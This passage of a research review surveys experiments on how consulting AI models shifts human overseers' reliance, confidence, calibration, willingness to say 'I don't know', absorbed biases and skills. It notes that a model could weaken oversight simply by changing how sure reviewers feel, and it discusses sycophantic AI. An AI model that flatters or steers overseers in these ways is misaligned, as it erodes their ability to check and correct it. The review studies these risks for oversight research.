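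Reliance could also grow in ways that their experiments did not measure. Participants had to consult the assistant on every question in the advice phase and could not look anything up. A working overseer might at first ask a model about only the hardest cases and later ask it about all of them, or might gradually stop checking the evidence it cites. Oberman gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right. The driver's total reliance can rise a great deal even if each recommendation is no more persuasive than before.

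### Studies that last days or months

Most studies of reliance last a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. Few of the longer studies measure how people respond to advice whose quality the researchers know.

In the largest study of daily advice-taking considered here, people's reported reliance increased slightly. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. They rated themselves more likely to take its advice as the sessions went on, by about 0.08 points per session. They also rated the model as more competent and useful over time. These changes appeared whether or not the model used personal information about the participant.

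These results are weak evidence that use builds reliance. The ratings record only what people said about the advice, and because all the groups used AI, the study cannot separate the effect of consulting a model from the effect of answering the same questions every day. The study also included a behavioural test in which participants could accept impossible suggestions from the AI. Participants took it only once, after the fifth session, so it could compare the groups but not show whether anyone's reliance had grown.

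In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found a pattern closer to the one in the short experiments. Participants discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. They generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, but did not grow from week to week. It supports one part of Oberman's model, that some kinds of message make people more inclined than others to seek an AI's advice. Feeling understood by the AI explained more of the difference than any increase in certainty.

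Evidence from studies lasting about a month or more is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), people used AI for assigned social and emotional purposes for five weeks. They reported more attachment to it and more satisfaction, but their dependency did not measurably increase. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, then discussed them with an AI that tried to correct their mistakes. The discussions raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the first session, 15 points two weeks later and 26 points after four weeks. These gains do not show a steady rise in the AI's influence, and their size also depended on how many mistakes people made before the discussions. The researchers had tested the items beforehand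 and removed those the AI misclassified, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people became more willing to accept bad advice.

The study that most resembles professional oversight is a field study of logistics experts by Kahr and colleagues (2025), which de Jong summarises. The experts came to trust an AI planning system over time despite recognising its imperfections. Their trust also depended on how transparent and consistent the system was. Unlike many overseers, logistics experts can often see whether a plan worked. The study also examined trust and did not establish whether the experts could still plan well without the system.

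None of these studies settles how months of consultation affect overseers. Small increases in reported reliance are plausible, and growing trust among professionals is a reason for concern, but no one has yet reliably measured whether long-term users accept a model's wrong advice more often than new users do.

### Why overseers often lack prompt feedback

The experiments suggest that feedback affects reliance more than the number of consultations does, but feedback is often hard for overseers to get. Jones and colleagues note that people usually ask AI about things they do not know, so they may not recognise a wrong answer. Outcomes can also take a long time to appear, depend on many other factors, or never become clear.

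All of these problems arise in oversight. A grader may consult a model because nobody has agreed on a score for a difficult answer. A flaw in code that a reviewer approved may emerge months later, after other people have changed the program. An auditor who overlooks well-hidden misconduct may never find out.

The feedback that does arrive may also be lopsided. If a reviewer wrongly rejects code because a model flagged it, the code's author has a reason to object, but if the reviewer wrongly approves code because the model rated it safe, nobody may look at it again. The reviewer would then learn more about the model's false alarms than about its more dangerous false reassurances, and might take the lack of complaints as a sign that the model is reliable.

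Professional overseers could do better than the participants in these experiments, most of whom were students and none of whom were paid extra for correct answers. But knowing the subject may not be enough. Participants who rated themselves as more expert were more accurate at first, but they were no better at resisting the assistant's arguments. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

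Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered more. Jones and colleagues combined the four experiments and estimated that a language model had an advantage of about 17 percentage points in arguing for the truth over a falsehood when participants had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point when they had been 50% confident. An overseer who consults a model on a hard case is probably closer to 50%.

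## Does a model's confidence become the person's confidence?

An overseer who feels sure of a verdict usually records it and moves on, while one with doubts may reread the evidence, ask a colleague or answer "I don't know". Confidence also affects whether people overrule a model. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered questions and rated their confidence before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if they had chosen the lowest of five confidence levels, and 36% of the time if they had chosen the highest. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people with less confidence in themselves were more willing to hand decisions to an AI, although their beliefs about the AI mattered more.

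In confidence transfer, a person's confidence moves toward the confidence a model displays, whether or not the person becomes more accurate. A model could therefore weaken oversight just by changing how sure people feel.

### Before, during and after AI help

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in 270 people in the United States. Participants read short profiles with details such as age and occupation, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, on different profiles each time. They used one slider to give both their answer and their confidence in it, from 51% to 100%.

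In the middle stage, participants still gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's prediction and confidence for each profile, so any change in their confidence ratings had to come from what they had seen on earlier profiles. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles in this stage, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants were right about 64% of the time without help.

The researchers averaged each person's confidence within a stage and measured how far it was from 80.4%. An average of either 70.4% or 90.4% would be 10 points away. This distance shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI joined in, a small to moderate effect. In the last stage, with the AI gone, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Accuracy did not change detectably from stage to stage.

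Participants' confidence moved in all three groups, and the AI's role made no detectable difference. One group took the AI's advice and made the final decision. In another, the computer picked whichever answer came with more confidence. The third group only watched the AI decide, which is close to what someone monitoring an AI agent does.

Feedback weakened the effect, much as it limited reliance on a bad assistant in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants who were told after each answer whether it was right were not detectably closer to the AI's confidence in the last stage than in the first, while those who received no feedback were 0.41 standard deviations closer.

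The main weakness of the experiment is that every group worked with an AI. Most participants began less confident than the AI, so if practice alone had made them surer of themselves, that would have looked like alignment. Li and colleagues point out that some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, but this could also have happened without an AI, because people who give unusually high ratings often give lower ones the next time.

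In the second study of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) had 300 people plan four events, such as a camping trip, and gave a random half of them ChatGPT's suggestions for the second and third. Average self-confidence after planning those two events did not differ detectably between the groups. The researchers still infer that the advice modestly boosted self-confidence, because confidence before planning predicted confidence afterward less strongly among people who saw it (p = 0.042). On the fourth event, which everyone planned without AI, the earlier advice had no detectable effect on self-confidence.

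This is some evidence against lasting transfer, but the two experiments differed a great deal. ChatGPT's suggestions came without a confidence figure, and participants saw them twice, compared with 40 times in the other experiment. So far, the evidence that a model's confidence still affects people's own confidence after the model is gone comes mainly from one experiment without a comparison group.

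### How borrowed confidence affects calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are right. People are often badly calibrated even without AI. When Jones and colleagues tried out their questions on people working alone, average confidence was 64% and average accuracy was 47%.

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, as Li and colleagues did. They sort a person's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

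expected calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

Suppose a grader scores 100 answers before and after a period of working with a model, with the same accuracy each time:

| | Verdicts | Correct | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard answers | 60 | 33 (55%) | 60% | 76% |
| Easier answers | 40 | 31 (77.5%) | 85% | 86% |

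At first the gaps are 5 and 7.5 points, so the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6 points. After the change, the gaps are 21 and 8.5 points, and the error is 16 points. If the grader asks a colleague about every verdict with less than 70% confidence, the colleague at first sees all 60 hard answers, including the 27 the grader got wrong, but after the change sees none of the 60.

Even a well-calibrated model can make a person's calibration worse. The AI in the experiment by Li and colleagues was close to perfectly calibrated, with about 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, but most participants were much less accurate than it was. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence closer to the AI's made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving closer improved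 their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident, so moving closer also helped them, up to a point.

Confidence also became less useful for telling good judges from poor ones. In the first stage, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but there was no significant correlation in the later stages. A manager who gave more weight to the more confident of two graders would have gained little at first, and perhaps nothing later.

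Language models may not be as well calibrated as that AI. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating a model's confident wording as a calibrated probability unless someone has validated it for the specific task. An overseer who adopts the confidence of a badly calibrated model may end up with a level of confidence that doesn't match even the model's own accuracy.

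However, greater self-confidence may make people defer less. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more of its correct advice and accepted less of its wrong advice. Li and colleagues think these people had become surer of their own answers and so stuck to them. Consistent with this, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Are You Really Sure?* that helping people calibrate their self-confidence reduced underreliance but not overreliance. If consulting a model makes overseers more confident in their initial answers, it could make them harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

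### Confidence after seeing the model's answer

People's confidence moves closer to the model's after they see its advice. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the average confidence of participants who used the AI as an adviser was 7.9 points away from the AI's for first answers and 3.0 points away for final answers. The gap in final answers was smaller when the participant agreed with the AI (3.3 points) than when they did not (6.8 points).

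People's confidence can depend more on how certain an AI appears than on whether it is right. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference between correct and incorrect advice was about half as large. The cases where the AI was less certain may also have been harder for people, which could explain some of the effect of certainty.

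This sensitivity can be useful if the displayed certainty is accurate. In *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, 458 people classified images. AI advice could make them overconfident, but displaying how certain the AI was reduced their overconfidence. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one of three displays of a language model's uncertainty were slightly less confident in themselves (averages of 3.96 to 4.16) than people in the baseline condition (4.25).

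More confident wording does not always make a model more persuasive. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), an experiment with 304 people, found that a moderately confident tone moved people toward the AI's position. Hedged answers could push them away, and very definite language could discourage them from changing their minds. An overseer might therefore be more vulnerable to a model that sounds measured than to one that sounds certain.

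### Fewer people say "I don't know"

When overseers admit they don't know, someone else has a reason to look at the case. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to AI makes such admissions rarer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them.

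The researchers asked about details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. One question was what vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy. The answer is a Toyota Aygo, but the model's three recorded answers were a Fiat 500, an Alfa Romeo and a Fiat 600. Because the advice was so poor, participants who followed it could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool.

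In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The last three experiments also offered some participants ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". In the fifth, the model's answer appeared automatically, so nobody had to ask for it:

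| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People who had AI advice attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced correct answers that some of them would otherwise have given, not just filled gaps in their knowledge.

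Only the third experiment measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the unpaid group averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, and the paid group averaged 37.7 and 73.5. People also rated their confidence after answering "I don't know", which probably lowered the averages without AI. But even if all those ratings had been zero, the unpaid group's average confidence in the actual answers it gave without AI would have been only about 36.

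Payment reduced the harm somewhat. It raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, though only to between 14% and 17%. When people had to request the advice, paid participants requested it less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. Payment also made people with AI somewhat more willing to say "I don't know" in the fourth and fifth experiments, but they still did so far less often than people without AI.

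Under these payment rules, answering a question is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is better than even. A participant who declined every question would have lost nothing. Based on the figures in the table, paid participants with AI in the third experiment lost about 38 cents on average over the six questions, while those without it lost about 7 cents.

The researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong, so these experiments do not estimate how much harm AI advice does on average. With a model that is usually right, the same readiness to answer could raise accuracy, though Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people would say "I don't know" as rarely with such a model. The researchers also did not vary how confident the model sounded, so the results show that a plainly stated answer can make people more confident, but not that their confidence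 moves to match the model's.

An AI that is mostly helpful may still discourage checking. In the first study by Colombatto and colleagues, 200 people planned events and could choose whether to see ChatGPT's suggestions for each one. The researchers had deleted one key step from those suggestions. Plans by people who took the advice covered 55% of the points in a reference answer, compared with 27% for those who declined it. But people who declined were more likely to include the missing step, though few in either group did. Those who took the advice may also have been different to begin with. Still, an overseer could face the same problem if a model's review of some code is more thorough than their own but omits the one flaw that matters.

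### When the model disagrees

AI advice lowered people's confidence in an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports that 440 people had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the player had given them. They rated their confidence, saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, and predicted again. The researchers had set the estimate above or below each person's first prediction.

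People's confidence fell after they received the advice, and it fell most among those who rejected it and kept their own answer. Initial confidence also affected whether people moved toward the advice, at least among those whose confidence matched their accuracy. In that group, 48% of people with low confidence did so, compared with 14% of people with high confidence. The experiment had no control group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from having to reconsider.

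The film experiments seem to contradict this. Wrong advice there must often have conflicted with what people half remembered, yet their confidence rose, which Marcoccia and colleagues found surprising. A likely explanation is that their participants had not committed to an answer before seeing the model's, and many had no firm view for it to contradict. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had each already recorded a prediction, and the advice always conflicted with it.

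Tsuchiya and Baba found both effects in one experiment, although the disagreement there was among the AIs. When people predicting incomes saw three AI advisers agree, their confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 on a scale from 0 to 6. When the advisers split, it fell from 3.47 to 3.26. Confidence moved in the same directions on the other two tasks.

The two patterns are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that people become more confident when a model agrees with them and less confident when it disagrees. Both changes would make an overseer more likely to accept the model's output, because an overseer who agrees with the model would have less reason to keep checking, and one who disagrees would be less willing to overrule it. This is an inference from separate experiments on ordinary tasks, and nobody has tested it on people who oversee AI.

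There is also some evidence against it. In the first study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who requested advice but made little use of it ended up more confident in their own planning. They had not written a plan before seeing the suggestions, though, so the AI was not contradicting an answer they had already given.

Moreover, both changes can be rational. Take a person who is right 64% of the time on yes-or-no questions and an AI that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

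(0.64 × 0.80) / (0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.20) ≈ 88%

When the person and the AI disagree, the person has only about a 31% chance of being right. A sensible person would therefore become more confident when the AI agrees and much less confident when it disagrees. But if the AI's errors all fell on questions that the person also got wrong, agreement would justify only 76% confidence. If an overseer's errors came to resemble the model's, the two would agree more often, but each agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

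Such an overseer might also find it harder to notice that the model was unreliable. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without feedback use their own confidence to judge an adviser. Overseers whose confidence had moved toward the model's would be judging the model partly by confidence that came from the model itself.

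## What happens to people's own judgment after they have worked with a model?

People who work with a biased model can start making the same errors when they work alone, and people who let an assistant solve problems for them do worse once they lose it. Controlled experiments support both findings, although most lasted a single session. Accurate advice can also improve the judgments people make alone.

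Absorbing a model's bias costs an overseer independence of error, while losing skill costs independence of ability.

### Absorbing a model's bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people's first answers drift toward those of an AI they have been consulting. To build the AI, they flashed groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked 50 people whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these answers classified about 65% of new groups as more sad.

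The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When individual labels are hard to predict, a network can match more of them by favouring the more common label. A network trained on nearly perfect labels with the same 3-point bias did not exaggerate it, but one trained on random labels with that bias labelled every group sad. Models trained on human ratings of difficult material could plausibly exaggerate biases in the same way.

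Fifty new people practised alone on 150 groups of faces and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more groups with the AI. For each group they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs, which they did in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers also shifted towards the AI's bias, even though they gave them before seeing its answer for that group. On average, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last. By then they had taken on about three quarters of the AI's bias.

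The researchers ran the same procedure with answers from other people, and with false labels on both kinds of answers:

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first answers, first block | "More sad" in first answers, last block | Switched when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 17% |
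| Other people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 32% |
| Other people | Another person | No significant rise (average 51.5%) | No significant rise (average 51.5%) | 11% |

People who knowingly saw other people's answers did not become detectably more biased. This was partly because the human advisers answered "more sad" only about 55% of the time, so they had less bias to pass on than the AI did. But the tests with false labels show that the stated source also mattered. The AI's answers had less effect when participants thought they came from a person, and the human answers produced a bias only when participants thought they came from an AI. Participants may have assumed that an AI would be better than a stranger at this task, in which case it was reasonable for them to learn from it.

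### Bias that accuracy scores can miss

In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. Each person worked with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one, and a biased one whose estimates were about 25 points too high on average. Participants again gave their own estimate first. They overestimated by 0.6 points on average when working alone and by 2.7 points when working with the biased algorithm. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm, for five times as long. They showed a bias of 5 points, which grew from block to block. This is about a fifth of the algorithm's bias, a much smaller share than in the experiment with faces.

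The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5. Because this algorithm was always right, its answers also served as feedback on how far off participants had been.

The biased algorithm did not measurably change the average size of people's errors, which was 14.7 points, compared with 15.0 when they worked alone. Anyone tracking only accuracy would have missed the bias. The same thing could happen to a grader who works with a lenient model. Suppose the grader judges 100 answers, 50 of them acceptable, and at first accepts 15 bad answers and rejects 15 good ones. After months with the model, the grader accepts 21 bad answers and rejects 10 good ones. The grader's acceptance rate has risen from 50% to 61%, about the size of the shift in the faces experiment. Accuracy has barely changed, from 70% to 69%, but the grader now accepts 40% more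 bad answers.

Participants also misjudged how much the algorithms had influenced them. They reported that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured effects of about the same size. A lab that asked its graders whether a model had influenced them could easily be falsely reassured.

People's judgments may shift even when they receive no advice. In one experiment, participants saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, an AI image generator. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. When asked to pick the likeliest financial manager from a line-up of six people, participants chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterward. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. Overseers read large amounts of model output as part of their job, so they could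 absorb some of a model's assumptions without asking it for advice.

### Errors that remain when the model is gone

In the experiments with faces and dots, the AI was available throughout. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, removed the AI. Participants looked at images of simulated tissue made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each sample showed a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the others if most were light. Everyone had to pass a practice test before starting.

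The AI gave correct advice except on one kind of sample, with a 40/60 split between the colours, which it always got wrong. The first experiment tested only what happened while the AI was present. Students who saw its advice misclassified 2.2 of the ten misleading samples on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. In the two later experiments, 396 people completed two phases, and some of them had the AI for only one. The table shows how often they misclassified the misleading samples:

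| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had worked with the AI kept making its error after they no longer had its help, but made almost no errors on other samples. They also applied the error to new cases. When Vicente and Matute added samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not settle, people who had used the AI chose the answer that matched its bias more often than people who had never used it. In the second experiment, they chose that answer for an average of 2.9 of five such samples, compared with 2.2 for the others.

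Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who used the AI reported detecting errors in its advice, as did 81% of participants in the third. Practicing the task without help first did not protect people either. Their error rate rose from 7% to 37% once they had the AI's advice, although the researchers had expected them to resist the bad advice.

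The researchers offer two explanations for the lingering errors. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The drop from 35% to 18% in the second experiment fits the first explanation. But the third experiment found no significant drop, and the answers to the evenly split samples suggest that some people had learned a rule. This matters for oversight because a break from the model might restore attention but would not necessarily correct a false rule.

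The unaided phase followed immediately, so neither this study nor the one by Glickman and Sharot shows how long people keep a bias they absorbed from a model. The participants also had no professional experience with the task. An expert with firm views might resist a model that contradicted a clear rule, but many grading rubrics leave far more room for interpretation than a count of coloured cells.

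### Skill and persistence after the help ends

A person can also become worse at a task without picking up any bias. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant while they worked through fraction problems or reading questions, and could get a correct answer just by asking. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tackled three more problems alone. They could skip a problem at no cost, and their pay did not depend on being right. The table shows the results for these last three problems:

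| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the first experiment is probably exaggerated. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying answers, so more weak solvers may have stayed in the AI group. The second experiment screened people with a test that everyone took before the AI was available. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

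How well people did without the assistant seemed to depend on how they had used it. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked for answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65% of the problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group that never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

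Some of the gap is practice that the AI users missed, since the people without AI spent the fifteen minutes practising and everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer. Such brief chatbot use is unlikely to have taken away anyone's ability to work with fractions. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. Overseers who are used to a model's summaries of long logs may likewise have less patience for reading the logs, though they have professional reasons to persist that these participants lacked.

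The experiments tested people right after they lost access to the AI, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts. The researchers cite some evidence that it can. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, and Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that practising mathematics with GPT-4 made high school students perform worse later without it. A version of the assistant designed to guide students prevented some of the harm.

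The four-week study of real and fake news by Rani and colleagues also tested people without help in each session, before they talked to the AI and again afterward, on new items. By the fourth week, accuracy right after the conversations was 15.3 percentage points lower than in the first session. Accuracy before the conversations was 6.8 points lower, but this difference was not statistically significant. Much of the decline therefore seems to have been an effect of having just used the AI, such as fatigue or dependence, that wore off between sessions. At the very least, four weeks of AI help did not make people noticeably better at the task.

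Almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes, while people recognised real news about as well as before. They seem to have become worse at telling the two apart rather than simply more trusting, since more trust should have led them to get more of the real items right. Yet 18 of the 67 participants grew more convinced over the four weeks that the AI was teaching them something useful. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or a harder set of items could also explain the decline.

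### Evidence from experienced doctors

The best-known evidence about working professionals comes from a study of colonoscopies, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors at four Polish centres began using an AI tool that helps them find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared how well the doctors did in colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after.

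Budzyń and colleagues report that, among the 1,443 patients, the share in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth. The medical news site HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the decline. It adds that exposure to AI still predicted lower detection in an analysis that included patients' age and sex.

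This before-and-after study cannot show that the AI caused the decline. It had no comparison centres without the tool, so changes in workload, staffing or patients' health over those six months could have had a similar effect. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Even if it was the only cause, doctors might have searched less carefully when the tool was off without having lost any ability. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and speculated that overreliance on AI partly explained it.

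*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, however, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, interprets its results as a sign that doctors who use AI detection learn from it over time. So it is too early to say that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy.

### Drift in scientists' ratings

Overseers often have to score things that have no correct answer, such as the quality of a research proposal. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, though the participants weren't told this. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

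The rise was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of drift in any particular direction, despite the paper's title. The study also cannot show that AI caused any change, because every participant rated AI-generated ideas and no comparison group saw only human ones. Familiarity with the rating form or with the repeated idea could have had the same effect. Participants did not ask a model for its opinion of the ideas, so the study concerns exposure to AI output more than advice-taking.

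Zhang and colleagues show more clearly that individual ratings were unstable. They calculate that a person's rating of an idea would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise. They detected no change in how much importance participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

This instability makes it hard to detect drift in an individual overseer. A lab could ask a grader to score the same answers again after a year, but it would learn very little from one repeated answer. If the noise is independent between answers, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. With 20 repeated answers, the smallest detectable change in the grader's average score would be 4.4/√20, or about 1 point, so the lab could detect a substantial shift in leniency but might miss a smaller one.

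Even a small shift in how people rate ideas can mislead developers. Zhang and colleagues used the first round of ratings to adjust how their system chose ideas, and participants rated the new selection 0.29 points higher. But the rating of the human-written idea, which had not changed, rose by more, so the higher score was not good evidence that the system had improved.

### When advice teaches

The experiments by Schultze and colleagues, in which advice on earlier distances improved students' first estimates of later ones, are the clearest evidence that advice can strengthen unaided judgment. The researchers also tested how much the quality of the adviser matters. In one experiment, 132 students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella. Some received advice from the best of 61 earlier participants, some from the middle-ranked one and some from the worst, and the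 rest had no advice. These are the average errors in the students' first estimates, leaving out the first object, which they judged before receiving any advice:

| Adviser | Average error of first estimates |
|---|---|
| Best | 84% |
| Middle-ranked | 120% |
| Worst | 235% |
| None | 199% |

Advice from the best and middle-ranked advisers clearly helped. The group with the worst adviser did not do significantly worse than the group without advice. In a further experiment on estimating distances, advice from the best adviser cut the error in first estimates from about 62% to 34%, while advice from the worst had no significant effect. Telling students how good their adviser was made no detectable difference to how much they learned. The students did not see the correct answers, so they must have judged the advice partly by how plausible it seemed.

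Most of the students' improvement came from a better sense of scale, such as whether distances in Europe tend to be hundreds or thousands of kilometres. They hardly improved at putting the distances in the right order. By analogy, a grader might learn from a model how strict to be without getting better at recognising which of two answers is stronger.

People do not necessarily learn from a model that performs better than they do. De Jong cites a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model outperformed them.

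### What decides between learning and loss

A model that is usually right but has a consistent blind spot may threaten an overseer's independence more than one that is obviously unreliable. The worst adviser in the weight experiment was off by 523% on average, so students could often tell that the advice was absurd. Schultze and colleagues caution that poor advice might do more harm if it were plausible, or if the task were too hard for people to recognise bad advice. The biased AIs in the other experiments were more like this. The one that judged tissue samples was right on 50 of 60 samples in the first two experiments, which gave people a reason to trust it on the ten it got wrong.

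Feedback can help people separate what a model gets right from what it gets wrong. None of these experiments tested whether feedback stops people from absorbing a model's bias, but there are reasons to expect it would help. People shown the right answers would have seen that the model was misleading them, and feedback weakened the lasting influence of an AI's confidence in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Feedback is less useful to people who have not tried to answer for themselves. In the fraction experiments, participants saw a correct solution only after entering a wrong answer, so those who copied the assistant's correct answers had few mistakes to learn from.

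Learning also seems to depend on whether people still do the work themselves. De Jong points to the difference between asking for hints and asking for answers, and to research on chess players by Riedl and Bogert (2026), in which players improved or stagnated depending on how they used AI feedback. In the news study by Rani and colleagues, people whose conversations included more guiding questions from the AI were later somewhat better at spotting fakes alone (a correlation of 0.29), but slightly less accurate during the conversations. The study examined many conversational strategies, however, so the 0.29 correlation could be due to chance.

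Doing the work first may protect an overseer's skill, but it does not prevent bias. The people who judged faces and dots made their own judgment every time before seeing the AI's, and still picked up its bias. A grader who scores each answer before seeing the model's verdict gets regular practice, but also learns from every verdict how the model grades. Without correct answers from another source, the grader has no reliable way to know which of the model's judgments to ignore.

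## Do people who consult the same model come to share its views?

A grader who absorbs a model's habits distorts only their own scores, but if a whole team consults the same model, its members may all absorb the same habits, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Two recent experiments suggest that shared advice does make people's judgments more alike, and that a single consultation can be enough. In one, a coding agent led professional analysts toward whichever methods it favoured. In the other, chatbots brought the views of people with opposite inclinations closer together, even though the chatbots' answers tended to support each person's own inclination.

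### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with a randomised trial of 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had.

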